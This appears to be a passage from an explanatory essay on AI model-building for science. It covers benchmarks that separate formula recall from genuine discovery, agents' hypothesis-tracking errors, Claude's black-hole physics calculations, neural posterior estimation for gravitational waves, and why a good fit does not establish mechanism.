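*Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) raises a more basic objection, which would apply even to a system with a perfect memory and no bad habits. Searching through hypotheses requires a problem statement and a set of basic concepts, and much of scientific discovery consists of finding those. In the nerve cell task, people had already done this. They had decided that seven features were enough to describe a recording, and they told the language model that ion channels were missing. The program also treats the whole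 cell as a single point with one voltage. If the mismatch came from the cell's branching shape, adding channels would have been the wrong fix, even if it improved the score.

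## How model-building systems have been tested

Judging by the tests published in 2025 and 2026, Macke, Gedon and Wahl are largely right that researchers have mostly tried model-building systems on problems with known answers. Darth Sahara reports that they also consider the evidence of success on new phenomena still too thin. That claim is harder to judge, because when nobody understands a phenomenon, there is no known answer to check a system's model against.

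### The weakness of rediscovery

When a system finds a law that scientists already know, researchers call it a rediscovery. Such claims go back at least to the 1980s, when an early AI program called BACON supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist of science Collins objects that BACON worked on data that already fitted Kepler's laws. It didn't have to find the pattern in raw observations or make those observations itself.

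People have also chosen the variables beforehand, as in ModelSMC's nerve cell task. Someone who lists each planet's distance from the Sun next to the time it takes to orbit has already done a large part of the discovery.

Language models may also have seen the answer in training, which was already a concern with ModelSMC's results. Given columns labeled speed, angle and distance, a language model can write down v² sin(2θ)/g without using the data. In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found signs of this when they tested a small model on 100 well-known physics equations often used as a test set. Its error dropped suddenly within the first few attempts, whereas a search guided by data should improve more gradually.

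A more direct check is to withhold the data. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* presents SciLaws-Bench, a set of 118 problems from current research in six disciplines. Before the main test, the models saw only a description of the input and output variables and had to try five times to write the best published formula from memory. A formula counted as recalled if at least three of the five attempts had the right structure. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled 44 percent of the formulas in September 2026, the highest rate of the fourteen models tested. All fourteen recalled the same 11 formulas, and none recalled 46 others.

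So a high score on rediscovery may reflect a good memory, even for formulas that are not in any textbook.

### Disguising the answer

LLM-SRBench has 239 problems, which Shojaee and colleagues built in two ways to make recitation harder. For 111 of them, they rearranged a known equation. The ball equation from school physics, for instance, could become a problem in which the distance and angle are given and the speed is unknown:

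v = √(g d / sin(2θ))

The rearranged form describes the same physics but appears in fewer textbooks. Shojaee and colleagues also threw out any rearranged problem that a language model could solve without data.

For the other 128 problems, they added invented terms to familiar ones. In chemistry, the equation for a substance's reaction rate often includes a term like kA², where A is the substance's concentration. A problem might add a term like kA²/(1 + βA⁴), which levels off and then declines at high concentrations. A model that has only memorized the standard rate law will miss the added term.

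Another language model, GPT-4o, scores the answers by comparing the structure of each proposed equation with that of the correct one, ignoring the values of the constants. Two of the researchers checked 130 of these judgments by hand and agreed with 94.6 percent. In April 2025, the best system solved 31.5 percent of the rearranged problems and 28.1 percent of those with invented terms. The language models used were already fairly weak at the time.

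Those scores are out of date. In October 2026, 机器之心's *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reported a score of 93.69 percent for SRHarness, Tsinghua University software that helps AI agents search for formulas. The percentage fits a set of 111 problems, which is the number of rearranged equations in LLM-SRBench, so those equations were probably the test. If so, the number solved rose from 35 to 104 in a year and a half.

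On an anonymized version of the test, SRHarness scored 72.97 percent with a DeepSeek model. The same model scored 20.72 percent in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex did about as well as SRHarness only with the much stronger GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Anonymizing a problem, for example by labeling the columns x₁ and x₂ instead of speed and angle, makes recitation harder, but it also removes context that a scientist would use. Someone who knows that a column contains angles will try a sine early. A lower score on anonymized problems can therefore mean that the model had been reciting, or that it had been making sensible use of background knowledge.

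### Laws that hold nowhere

*NewtonBench* (Zheng et al., 2025) tests agents in worlds with altered physical laws. In one, gravity weakens with the 1.5th power of distance rather than the square, so doubling the distance reduces the force to about 35 percent of its original value, instead of 25 percent under Newton's law. An agent that relies on Newton's law will be wrong, and it can discover this only by measuring.

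*NewtonBench* has 324 such tasks from 12 areas of physics. The agent has to choose its own experiments instead of being given a dataset. For instance, it might set two masses and a distance and read off the force. The tasks vary in how complicated the hidden law is and how much of a larger system surrounds it. In the simplest setting, the agent observes the law's output directly, while in the others it has to separate the law's effect from the rest of the system.

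GPT-5 had the best score on *NewtonBench*, whose first version appeared in October 2025. It recovered 75.9 percent of the laws overall but only 40.3 percent of those inside complex systems. Being able to run code made the stronger models perform worse. *Explore, Then Commit* (Mandve and Fernando, 2026) notes that the benchmark's creators linked some of these failures to agents settling too early on a hypothesis.

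The newest scores date from November 2026. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, tested three lighter models with and without EpiCompass, their software for keeping track of hypotheses and of the evidence for and against each one. The best of the three, Muse-Glimmer-30B, recovered 66.5 percent of the laws in a simple agent loop and 72.1 percent with EpiCompass. The average hides a wide range:

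| Hidden law | Observed directly | In a simple system | In a complex system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 94.4% | 97.2% | 83.3% |
| Medium | 90.3% | 83.3% | 61.1% |
| Hard | 70.8% | 51.4% | 16.7% |

The strongest models of late 2026 would presumably do better, but the pattern is still informative because real laws rarely appear in isolation.

Yu and colleagues also studied agents' errors in 243 NewtonBench runs with another of the models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The most common error, found in 25.1 percent of runs, was a claim that the agent's own measurements didn't support. In 15.7 percent, the agent noticed that evidence contradicted its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. EpiCompass reduced these rates to 19.8 and 9.5 percent. It did less to widen the range of hypotheses the agents considered, which is also a weakness of ModelSMC's search for missing ion channels.

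NewtonBench changes the laws but still tells the agent which variables are relevant, as *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out. The same article introduces a chemistry benchmark, ActiveSciBench-Chem, that leaves the agent to find the relevant variables itself. The agent can vary seven quantities in an enzyme reaction, including temperature, acidity and several concentrations, and has to work out how the reaction rate depends on them. In Yu and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.7 Flash, a light model, got 87.7 percent of these laws exactly right, and 90.1 percent with EpiCompass. So agents can now do a good part of the work of identifying relevant variables, but someone still has to choose the candidates.

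### Exploring an invented world

Other benchmarks put the agent in a simulated world and tell it less about what to look for. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), a simple example, starts with a room containing three movable balls and a decorative gray tile, where everything obeys ordinary physics. Each of the next fourteen scenes changes one physical law. The ordinary room is a control that tests whether an agent reports strange laws when there are none.

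In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), the agent proposes several rounds of experiments on bodies that move under unfamiliar laws. It then has to describe those laws in code and in words. The code is scored on how well it predicts the bodies' motion, and a language model compares the explanation with a human expert's.

The two scores can favor different models. When the benchmark appeared in May 2026, GPT-5.5 quickly made excellent predictions by using flexible equations, while Claude Opus 4.7 refined its ideas over the rounds and explained the strangest worlds more accurately. Mishra-Sharma, who co-wrote the benchmark, works at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so it would be good for someone else to repeat the comparison.

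Yu and colleagues' results from November show the same split between prediction and explanation within a single model. With EpiCompass, Gemini 3.7 Flash reduced its prediction error on DiscoverPhysics tenfold, from 0.121 to 0.012, but its explanation score fell slightly, from 0.539 to 0.506.

*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) tests agents in synthetic universes and scores separately whether they predict correctly and whether they recover the mechanism. An agent that predicts correctly without recovering the mechanism has found a "predictive alternative", in the benchmark's terms.

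### Predictions improve faster than explanations

Mandve and Fernando measured how much the two can differ. They ran two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, on medium-difficulty NewtonBench tasks, where the agents observed the laws directly and without noise. In the new procedure, a conventional program chose the measurements and the language model proposed the equations.

| Model and method | Average prediction error | Laws recovered |
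|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, choosing its own measurements | 2.514 | 16.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, new procedure | 0.202 | 40.3% |
| GPT-4.1, choosing its own measurements | 0.626 | 37.5% |
| GPT-4.1, new procedure | 0.149 | 43.1% |

The errors are on a logarithmic scale, where 0.149 means that predictions of large values are typically off by about 16 percent. GPT-4.1's error fell by three quarters, but the share of laws it recovered rose by less than six percentage points, and that rise came from only two of the twelve areas of physics. A formula can predict well over the range tested and still leave out a weak effect that becomes important outside that range.

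Mandve and Fernando also found that the error score could be misleading. One formula for the bending of light produced predictions at only 770 of 4,259 test points, but its error was a respectable 0.957 because the scoring skipped the other points.

MechBench, from the same Tsinghua group as SRHarness, scores the recovery of laws and mechanisms separately. The benchmark has 512 tasks (*From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, 2026). 机器之心 reported in October 2026 that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 35 percent of the laws in the core set but only 13.75 percent of the mechanisms. These figures probably understate what the best models could do at the time, because GPT-5.6 Sol was well behind GPT-6 at recovering hidden equations on SciLaws-Bench.

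*EurekaBench* (2026) compares seven agents with human scientists. The strongest agent predicted about as well as the scientists, but all seven scored well below them on insight, which is whether the proposed mechanism teaches something or helps guide future research. Insight is harder to grade than a prediction, so this comparison is less reliable than the others.

### Real data without an answer key

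An altered law of gravity is new to the agent, but the researchers who altered it know the correct formula. To test a system on something new to everyone, researchers have to use real data, for which no formula is known to be correct. Castro and colleagues did this with data on behavior, and Wahl and colleagues did it with data on mouse neurons.

SciLaws-Bench has two versions of each of its 118 problems, which allows a comparison between them. In the version with an answer key, it adds a new term to a published formula, adjusts the result to real data, and lets the agent query a simulator. Across all fourteen models, agents found the published part of the formula in 92 percent of cases when every model could recall it, and in 61 percent when none could. They recovered the complete formula, including the new term, in only 12 to 13 percent of cases, whether or not they could recall the published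 part. For the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a material absorbs light, all fourteen models found the published part but none found the new term.

GPT-6 did far better than that average. In September 2026 it recovered 42 percent of the complete formulas. It still recovered 39 percent on problems where no model could recall the published formula, so memory can't explain most of its success.

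In the other version, the agent receives real data and tries to beat the best published formula on measurements it hasn't seen. GPT-6 did so on about 27 (59 percent) of the 46 problems whose formulas no model could recall. This is the strongest benchmark evidence against the claim that AI has succeeded only where the answer was known.

The benchmark results do not show that GPT-6 explained anything new. The benchmark's creators favored problems where published formulas left room for improvement, and they supplied the variables. They also scored each formula's validity, meaning whether it respected known scientific constraints. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was more valid only 53.6 percent of the time, counting ties as half. In nuclear physics, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

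Without an answer key, the agent also has to choose the best of its own formulas. When GPT-5.4-mini chose among five of its own, 60 percent of the time another of the five was better on fit or validity and no worse on the other measure. GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 came much closer to submitting the best-fitting formula they had found.

The journalist 陈 (2026), in *把公式画成“图”，AI自动发现固体材料本构定律*, describes an engineering example outside the benchmarks. A system called GraphED searches for equations relating the forces on a solid to how it deforms. Engineers need such equations to predict, for example, whether a car body will withstand a crash. GraphED represents each formula as a network of operations. It analyzes several materials together, looking for one form of equation that suits them all and estimating separate constants for each.

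The researchers, based in Ningbo, China, supplied experimental data and designed templates that keep the formulas simple, and the system found the equations. These did better than traditional models built by hand by experts for alloy steel, lithium metal and oil-extended rubber. Because the equations are new and the data are real, this is a better example than any rediscovery. But the reported success is a better description of how the materials behave.

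### Tests in the laboratory

A laboratory experiment can confirm an AI's proposal without an answer key. Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026) describes one such test from October. An internal Claude model designed small proteins meant to attach tightly to toxins in scorpion venom. Anthropic's staff and Citrini Research, an investment research firm, together wrote a prompt and four follow-ups. Two biotechnology companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, tested 211 of the designs.

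机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026) reports that Claude produced 318,000 designs in 64 hours and that 17 of the 211 tested met the preset standard for binding. That 8 percent yield can be useful when a few good candidates are enough to continue. The experiments confirmed that these proteins bind, but they did not test a scientific model, because Claude's task was to make something that works, and a protein can bind even if its designer is wrong about why.

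The other prominent case is in dispute. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system with repeats like those of CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists use to edit genes. Two weeks later, Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the company's biology lab had used AI agents to find an unusual DNA pattern in the genetic code of viruses. Even if the discovery holds up, finding a pattern gives biologists something new to model, which is an earlier step than explaining it.

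These cases make it hard to argue that AI can only repeat what people already know, but they are weaker evidence against Macke, Gedon and Wahl's narrower claim about explaining new phenomena. The scorpion proteins passed a laboratory test but don't explain a phenomenon, and GraphED's equations describe materials well without establishing a mechanism. For a full counterexample, an AI would have to propose a mechanism for data nobody had explained, and the mechanism would have to hold up in a new experiment that could have proved it wrong.

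Collins would expect AI to do well on most of these tasks. He accepts that computers can make new discoveries in what he calls a closed space, with clean data or fixed rules, such as protein folding. He thinks the difficulty is agreeing on what counts as data, which requires working with other scientists. The benchmarks leave this out because their creators decided in advance what counts as data. But that gap in the tests doesn't establish his stronger conclusion that an AI outside the scientific community can never make a genuine discovery.

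### What scientists report

Scientists who use these tools tend to be more enthusiastic about their speed than about their ideas. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Science, an application for scientific work. *Test Driving Claude Science* (2026), by a University of Virginia author, describes trying it that day on a literature review and on a small data project that had been waiting for more than a year. The application worked for a couple of hours without help. The first attempt didn't deliver everything the author wanted, but the account still calls the result "a step change" from earlier ways of working. Mackenzie, in *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, reports that other scientists praised many of the application's features but thought its reasoning needed work.

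These are first impressions of a general research tool, and few of them concern model building. The physicist Matthew Schwartz had more time with Claude. In *Claude-shaped science*, a guest post on Anthropic's blog, Schwartz (2026) describes using it to build BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. Similar calculations come up in many sciences, and Claude found connections to ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. At first, these connections were often technically correct but of little scientific interest. Specialists in those fields then helped Schwartz steer the toolkit toward questions they cared about.

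## Black holes: fitting signals and calculating within a theory

News about Claude and black holes appeared within days of the Tübingen essay, and the two are easy to confuse. *Anthropic’s Says Its New AI Model Can Solve Black Hole Mysteries* (Dellinger, 2026), a Gizmodo story of 9 November, reported the release of two Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. iXBT covered the essay the same day and a black hole calculation by Claude on 10 November. Anthropic published its own account of the black hole work on 17 November.

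That work solved two open problems in theoretical physics, so it is relevant to whether AI succeeds only where scientists already know the answer. But Claude calculated the consequences of existing theories and did not fit a model to data. Astronomers do fit a model to data when they work out the masses of colliding black holes from gravitational waves, and Macke helped develop one of the AI methods they use.

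### When a gas turns into a black hole

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 solves two open problems* (2026) begins with the Hawking–Page transition. Stephen Hawking and Don Page described it in 1983 for anti-de Sitter space, a theoretical universe whose curvature sends outgoing radiation back, like the walls of a box. A black hole there can reach equilibrium with its own radiation instead of evaporating.

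In the five-dimensional version behind Claude's calculation, a black hole of radius r has the temperature

T = (2r² + L²) / (2πrL²)

where L is the radius of curvature of the space, in units that set the constants of nature to 1. Below about 0.45/L no radius solves this equation, so the space can contain only a gas of particles. Above that temperature there are two solutions. At T = 3/(2πL), or about 0.48/L, the two radii are L/2 and L. The smaller black hole is unstable, because it gets hotter as it shrinks and so loses energy ever faster. The larger one is stable, and above 0.48/L it is more probable than the gas.

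The contents of the whole space therefore change phase, from a gas to a large black hole. The change is abrupt, like the boiling of water, and physicists call such a transition first order.

Physicists study this artificial universe because a correspondence proposed in 1997 equates gravity inside it with a quantum theory without gravity on its boundary. The boundary theory here is N = 4 supersymmetric Yang–Mills theory, a highly symmetrical relative of the theory of quarks and gluons. In its low-temperature phase, particles are confined, occurring only in bound combinations, as quarks do inside a proton, while in its high-temperature phase they are free. Edward Witten matched this change to the Hawking–Page transition in 1998, according to the online physics notes *hawking page transition*.

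The boundary theory has an adjustable interaction strength, λ. Calculations with gravity are reliable when λ is large, and they give the abrupt transition. Reed (2026) explains in *Claude Fable 5.2 solves two black-hole problems* that when λ is small, the space is so tightly curved that it no longer has a definite shape, and the gravity calculation becomes impossible. The boundary theory gets easier to handle as λ shrinks, but nobody had worked out whether its transition was still abrupt.

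### The sign of one coefficient

A quantity called the Polyakov loop distinguishes the two phases. Its size, written u here, is 0 when the particles are confined and larger when they are free. Near the transition, each value of u has a kind of cost, the effective action, which is approximately

S(u) = au² + bu⁴

and the theory settles at the value of u with the lowest cost. The coefficient a falls from positive to negative as the temperature rises. In 2003, Ofer Aharony and colleagues showed that the type of transition depends on the sign of b. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Credits Claude Fable 5.2 for Weak-Coupling Physics Result* (2026) gives the two outcomes they left open as a single first-order transition or two continuous ones.

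A toy version shows why the sign matters. Suppose that u can only lie between 0 and 0.5, and that b is either 1 or −1:

| a (falls as the temperature rises) | Preferred u if b = 1 | Preferred u if b = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −0.1 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| −0.2 | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With a positive b, u begins to grow when a falls below zero and reaches its limit at a = −0.5. Those two points correspond to the two continuous transitions. With a negative b, u jumps straight from 0 to 0.5 once a falls below 0.25. At a = 0.2, for example, the cost is 0 at u = 0, rises to a peak of 0.01 at u = 0.32 and falls to −0.0125 at u = 0.5. A state at the peak is unstable.

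That hump has a counterpart in gravity. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Claude решил задачу по физике чёрных дыр*, reports that Claude's calculation gives three states that match the three gravitational solutions. The confined state corresponds to the gas, the unstable state to the small black hole, and the deconfined state to the large black hole.

Claude found that b = −1.481 × 10⁻³ λ². This formula applies at small λ, where b is always negative, so the transition there is abrupt. At λ = 0.1, b is only about −0.000015, but the jump is still not small. In the toy version, u jumps to 0.5 for any negative b, and a b closer to zero only moves the jump closer to the point where a gradual change would have begun.

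The calculation took so long because b appears only at three loops. Physicists calculate such quantities using a series of diagrams. Each additional loop represents a further round of interactions and makes the calculation much harder.

The result covers one end of the range of λ, and the older gravity calculation covers the other. According to Darth Sahara, the preprint includes the caveat that the abrupt transition may not persist at every value of λ in between.

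### A coordinator and several copies of Claude

A physicist set the problem, and several instances of Claude solved separate parts of it while another instance coordinated them. The preprint, dated 7 November, names the system only as an internal Claude research model, whereas Anthropic credits Fable 5.2, as EconoTimes points out.

Claude's programs reproduced exact solutions and published results for parts of the theory, and the physicist checked several known cases. A second Claude calculation, using a different method, gave the same coefficient. The comparison with published results is the most reassuring check, because two Claude calculations could share a misunderstanding. Darth Sahara mentions that some coefficients in one part of the calculation came from only one method. The preprint estimates that any error there would be too small to change the sign of b, and that sign determines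 the type of transition.

The articles by Darth Sahara, EconoTimes and Reed quote no outside physicists on the result. But the former theoretical physicist Matt von Hippel had recently written about a similar achievement in the same theory. His September guest post on Anthropic's website, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026), describes how he challenged AI companies to solve a problem from his old field. Claude solved it within about a month by calculating a nine-loop amplitude, a quantity physicists use to calculate the probabilities of particle collisions.

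Von Hippel had deliberately picked a problem that researchers knew how to solve in principle. He argues that progress in mathematics comes from new ideas, and that nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until someone finds it. The difficulty of a long computation is easier to judge beforehand. By that standard, the Hawking–Page result is an impressive computation. Physicists had known since 2003 which number they needed and what it would determine.

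### The modular bootstrap

Claude's other result concerns the modular bootstrap, a technique for testing candidate theories of quantum gravity. Anthropic says Claude found the exact limit of the technique's simplest version.

"Bootstrap" here means deducing what a theory can contain from consistency alone, without knowing its equations. The modular bootstrap applies to quantum theories in one dimension of space and one of time, which correspond to gravity in three dimensions. Such a theory has a list of possible energies, E, and physicists combine them into a sum over all states:

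Z(β) = Σ exp(−βE)

where β is 1 divided by the temperature. If space is a circle, exchanging the roles of space and time must leave this sum unchanged, which requires Z(β) = Z(4π²/β). The condition ties the theory's behavior at high temperatures to its behavior at low ones, and most lists of energies fail it.

A short argument shows how this leads to a limit. The lowest energy is −c/12, where c measures roughly how much the theory contains. Write x for 2πE and g for πc/6, so that the lowest state has x = −g. Comparing how the two sides of the condition change near β = 2π gives

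Σ x(x + g)(x − g − 3) exp(−x) = 0

The lowest state contributes nothing to this sum, because x + g is zero for it. If every other state had x greater than g + 3, every remaining term would be positive, and the sum could not be zero. So at least one other state has x of at most g + 3. This means the energy of the first excited state is at most c/6 + 0.48 above that of the lowest.

Simeon Hellerman published a slightly stricter bound of this kind in 2009. In the corresponding theories of gravity, it means that some particle or black hole has to appear at an energy no higher than the bound. Black holes become possible at about c/12, which is half the bound when c is large, so a theory containing only gravity and black holes satisfies it.

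Using more equations of this kind makes the test stricter. In 2019, Nima Afkhami-Jeddi, Thomas Hartman and Amirhossein Tajdini estimated by computer that, for large c, the version that ignores spin can lower the bound to about c/9.1. If that is the version Anthropic means, Claude has replaced a numerical estimate with an exact value. Physicists can use an exact limit to see when more computing power will stop helping and they need a stronger version of the technique.

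### Weighing black holes by their waves

Two black holes that orbit each other give off gravitational waves, which are ripples in spacetime. The waves carry away energy, so the black holes spiral together and merge. Detectors such as LIGO in the United States and Virgo in Italy record the end of this process as a signal that rises in pitch and strength and then dies away.

This problem fits the essay's scheme well. The model comes from Einstein's equations, which physicists solve approximately to predict the wave from any given pair of black holes. The simulator computes this wave and adds artificial detector noise. A pair has 15 parameters, including the two masses, the size and direction of each spin, the distance, the position in the sky and the tilt of the orbit.

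Some of these parameters can compensate for one another. Early in the spiral, the rate at which the pitch rises depends mainly on one combination of the masses, the chirp mass:

M = (m₁m₂)^(3/5) / (m₁ + m₂)^(1/5)

Two black holes of 30 solar masses each have a chirp mass of about 26, and so does a pair of 40 and 23. Later parts of the signal help distinguish the two pairs. The effects of distance and tilt are also hard to tell apart, because a pair seen edge-on sends a weaker signal toward Earth and can look like a more distant pair seen face-on.

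The standard way to get the posterior is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which typically calculates millions of waves for one event and takes hours to months. Dax, Green and colleagues, including Macke, introduced a much faster alternative called DINGO in *Real-time gravitational-wave science with neural posterior estimation* (2021). Like the work on nerve cells, DINGO uses neural posterior estimation with a normalizing flow. It was trained on five million simulated waves.

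Gravitational waves required some additions. The input has 24,096 numbers per detector, so another network first condenses the data from all detectors to 128 features. Detector noise changes from event to event, so the network also receives a measurement of the noise around the time of the event. Otherwise, a new network would have to be trained for each event. A signal reaches the detectors at slightly different times, so DINGO repeatedly estimates these times and shifts the data to align them. This way, the network doesn't have to learn every possible delay.

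DINGO needed about 20 seconds to analyze an event, compared with roughly a day for the standard code. Training a network took about ten days on one graphics processor, so a network starts to save time after about ten events. Dax and colleagues analyzed only eight events and used several networks, so the time savings come with later events.

They first tested calibration on 1,000 simulated signals and found no sign of a problem. Then they compared DINGO with the standard code on the eight real events, using a measure that is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap at all:

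| Comparison | Typical difference |
|---|---|
| Two runs of the standard code | 0.0007 |
| DINGO and the standard code | 0.0009 |
| Different wave models or noise estimates | 0.02 |

DINGO's results thus matched the standard code's almost as closely as two runs of the standard code match each other. For each of six events, one to three parameters differed by more than 0.002, the largest difference expected between two such runs. But switching to another approximation to Einstein's equations changed the results about twenty times as much as switching from the standard code to DINGO did.

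### Correcting the network's answer

A network's answer can still be off for a particular event, either because the network had too little training or because it isn't flexible enough, as *Fast and accurate parameter estimation of high-redshift sources with the Einstein Telescope* (2025) explains. A later version, DINGO-IS, adds a correction called importance sampling. It gives each parameter setting θ that the network proposes a weight:

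w = p(d | θ) × p(θ) / q(θ | d)

Here d is the recorded signal. The numerator is the likelihood times the prior, which is proportional to the true posterior, and the denominator is the probability the network gave to that setting. The weight is therefore low for settings the network proposed too often and high for those it proposed too rarely.

In the example of the thrown ball, the correct probability of a flat throw at a distance of 13 meters is 75 percent. Suppose a poorly trained network gives 50 percent and proposes 50 flat throws and 50 lobs. Each flat throw then gets a weight of 1.5 and each lob 0.5, so the flat throws make up the correct 75 percent of the total weight. Because the weights are uneven, the 100 samples are only as informative as 80 independent ones. This share, 80 percent, is the sampling efficiency, and a low value is a sign that the network did badly.

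The warning fails if the network never proposes a lob. Reweighting cannot restore the missing lobs, and the flat throws all have the same weight, so the efficiency is 100 percent. This is why *Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) states that the correction works only if the network's proposals cover every region where the true posterior is above zero.

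The correction slows the analysis somewhat, since each proposal needs its own simulated wave and likelihood. But when the efficiency is high enough, it needs far fewer likelihood calculations than conventional sampling, and they can all run in parallel, according to *Accelerated inference of microlensed gravitational waves with machine learning* (2025).

In *BilbyFlow*, Pinchbeck, Thrane and colleagues (2026) analyzed 38 real mergers of heavy black holes with their own software, which combines a network with the same correction. For 29 of them (76 percent), the efficiency was above 1 percent, which they accept as reliable, and the analysis took between 3 and 90 minutes. At an efficiency of 1 percent, 500,000 proposals are equivalent to only 5,000 independent samples. The other nine events did not exceed 1 percent, but astronomers can use the low efficiency to identify which events to analyze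 again with a slower method.

Most of the nerve cell models in the essay's field can't use this correction, because nobody can compute their likelihoods. For gravitational waves, the likelihood can be computed if the noise is Gaussian (random with a bell-curve distribution) and its properties stay constant. Real detector noise doesn't quite meet either condition. Dax and colleagues proposed training the network on simulated waves added to recorded noise, which would make the training data more realistic. But the likelihood would then have no exact formula, so an exact correction of this kind would be impossible.

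### Testing Einstein's theory

Recent studies have also used these methods to test the form of the model itself. *Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests*, from November 2026, uses DINGO with importance sampling to look for departures from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Its model has 21 parameters, some of which allow the wave to differ from Einstein's prediction. If general relativity is right and the rest of the model is accurate, the posteriors for those parameters should be consistent with zero.

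*Factorized neural posterior estimation for rapid and reliable inference* (2026) takes the simpler approach of training a separate flow for each of nine such parameters. Its results for GW150914, the first gravitational wave that LIGO detected, agreed well with earlier analyses.

Another extension compares explanations of a signal with and without a lens, a massive object between the black holes and Earth that distorts the waves. *Identification and characterization of distorted gravitational waves by lensing using deep learning* (2025) applied a version of DINGO to one simulated signal with this distortion. The analysis took about 40 seconds and gave a Bayes factor of about 10¹⁹ in favor of a lens, within a factor of 1.3 of the standard code's result.

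### Two ways to be wrong

Claude's value of b follows from the definition of the theory, so anyone who doubts it can check the derivation, but astronomical observations can't confirm or refute it. A correct value of b also isn't evidence that the theory describes nature. Our universe doesn't appear to be an anti-de Sitter space, since its expansion is speeding up, and no experiment has found the supersymmetric particles of the boundary theory.

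An estimate of a black hole's mass can be wrong even if every calculation is right. Comparing DINGO with the standard code checks only the calculation, and so does importance sampling. If the wave model is inaccurate, both methods will give the same wrong masses. The effect of changing the wave model was twenty times larger than the difference between the methods, which suggests that an inaccurate wave model is the more serious risk.

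The same problem complicates the search for departures from general relativity. A parameter that differs clearly from zero could mean that Einstein was wrong, but it could also come from an approximation in the predicted wave or a burst of noise in a detector. The fit alone can't distinguish these explanations, so physicists need other checks. They can see whether the effect recurs in other events, or subtract the predicted wave from the data and check whether only ordinary noise remains.

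Astronomers can occasionally check what they infer from a signal against an independent measurement. In August 2017, LIGO and Virgo detected a merger of two neutron stars, and telescopes then found its light in a galaxy about 130 million light-years away. The distance inferred from the gravitational waves agreed with the galaxy's distance as measured by other means. Black hole mergers rarely allow this kind of check, because most are expected to give off no light.

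## Why matching the observations does not establish the mechanism

Astronomers could check the distance to the 2017 neutron star merger because telescopes gave them a second way to measure it. Most parts of most models can't be checked this way, so scientists have to argue from a model's success that its parts are real. This is interpretation, the third stage in the Tübingen essay. Interpreting a model means saying which of its parts correspond to parts of the world, in terms that people can use.

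Even a correct formula may need interpreting. There are two ways to write the equation for the thrown ball:

d = v² sin(2θ) / g

d = (v cos θ) × (2v sin θ / g)

The equations v² sin 2θ / g and (v cos θ)(2v sin θ / g) give the same distance for every throw, so no measurement of distance could favor one over the other. But in the second version, v cos θ is the ball's forward speed and 2v sin θ / g is the time it spends in the air. A ball thrown at 24.5 degrees and 13 meters per second moves forward at 11.8 meters per second for 1.1 seconds, so it travels 13 meters. The angle 2θ in the first version comes from a trigonometric identity and doesn't correspond to anything in the throw. A program that returned the first version would have found the right equation, but someone would still have to notice that it contains the flight time.

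Under the heading "Lost in translation", Macke, Gedon and Wahl warn that a model can reproduce the observations exactly and still misdescribe the process behind them, as Darth Sahara reports. The reasoning comes down to three steps:

1. Different mechanisms can produce the same data.
2. Fitting compares only a model's output with the data.
3. So a good fit, by itself, can't show which of those mechanisms is the real one.

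Philosophers call this the underdetermination of theory by evidence. It resembles the degeneracy of the crab circuits, except that there the equations stayed the same and only the numbers differed. Bayes' rule expresses it in one line for two model structures, M₁ and M₂:

p(M₁ | x) / p(M₂ | x) = [p(x | M₁) / p(x | M₂)] × [p(M₁) / p(M₂)]

If both models give the data the same probability, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the data don't change the odds between the models.

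The second step still holds when scientists look inside a system, as they often do, because any internal part they measure becomes one more output that the model has to match. Hodgkin and Huxley, for example, measured the sodium and potassium currents separately and didn't have to guess them from the shape of the pulse. The step does matter less as scientists measure more of the inside.

### Two arrangements of the sky

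Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but about every two years it turns around and moves west for a couple of months. In the second century, Ptolemy accounted for this with an epicycle, a small circle that carries Mars while its center travels along a larger circle around Earth. In 1543 Copernicus put the Sun in the middle instead, so that Mars only seems to turn back when Earth overtakes it.

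With simple circles, the two accounts agree exactly. Take Earth's distance from the Sun as 1 and Mars's as 1.52, and imagine a map on which Mars is due north of the Sun and Earth is due east of it. Seen from Earth, Mars is then 1 unit west and 1.52 units north. For the Earth-centered version, start at Earth, go 1.52 units north to the center of the epicycle, then 1 unit west to Mars. This leads to the same point, and it does so on every other day too, because

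Earth to Mars = (Sun to Mars) − (Sun to Earth)

The large circle supplies the first term and the epicycle supplies the second. The epicycle is Earth's orbit with the direction reversed. Astronomers of the time could measure only the planets' directions, so they could also have made both circles ten times larger without changing any prediction.

(Real orbits aren't circles centered on the Sun, so both Ptolemy and Copernicus added further devices, and Copernicus's predictions were not clearly better.)

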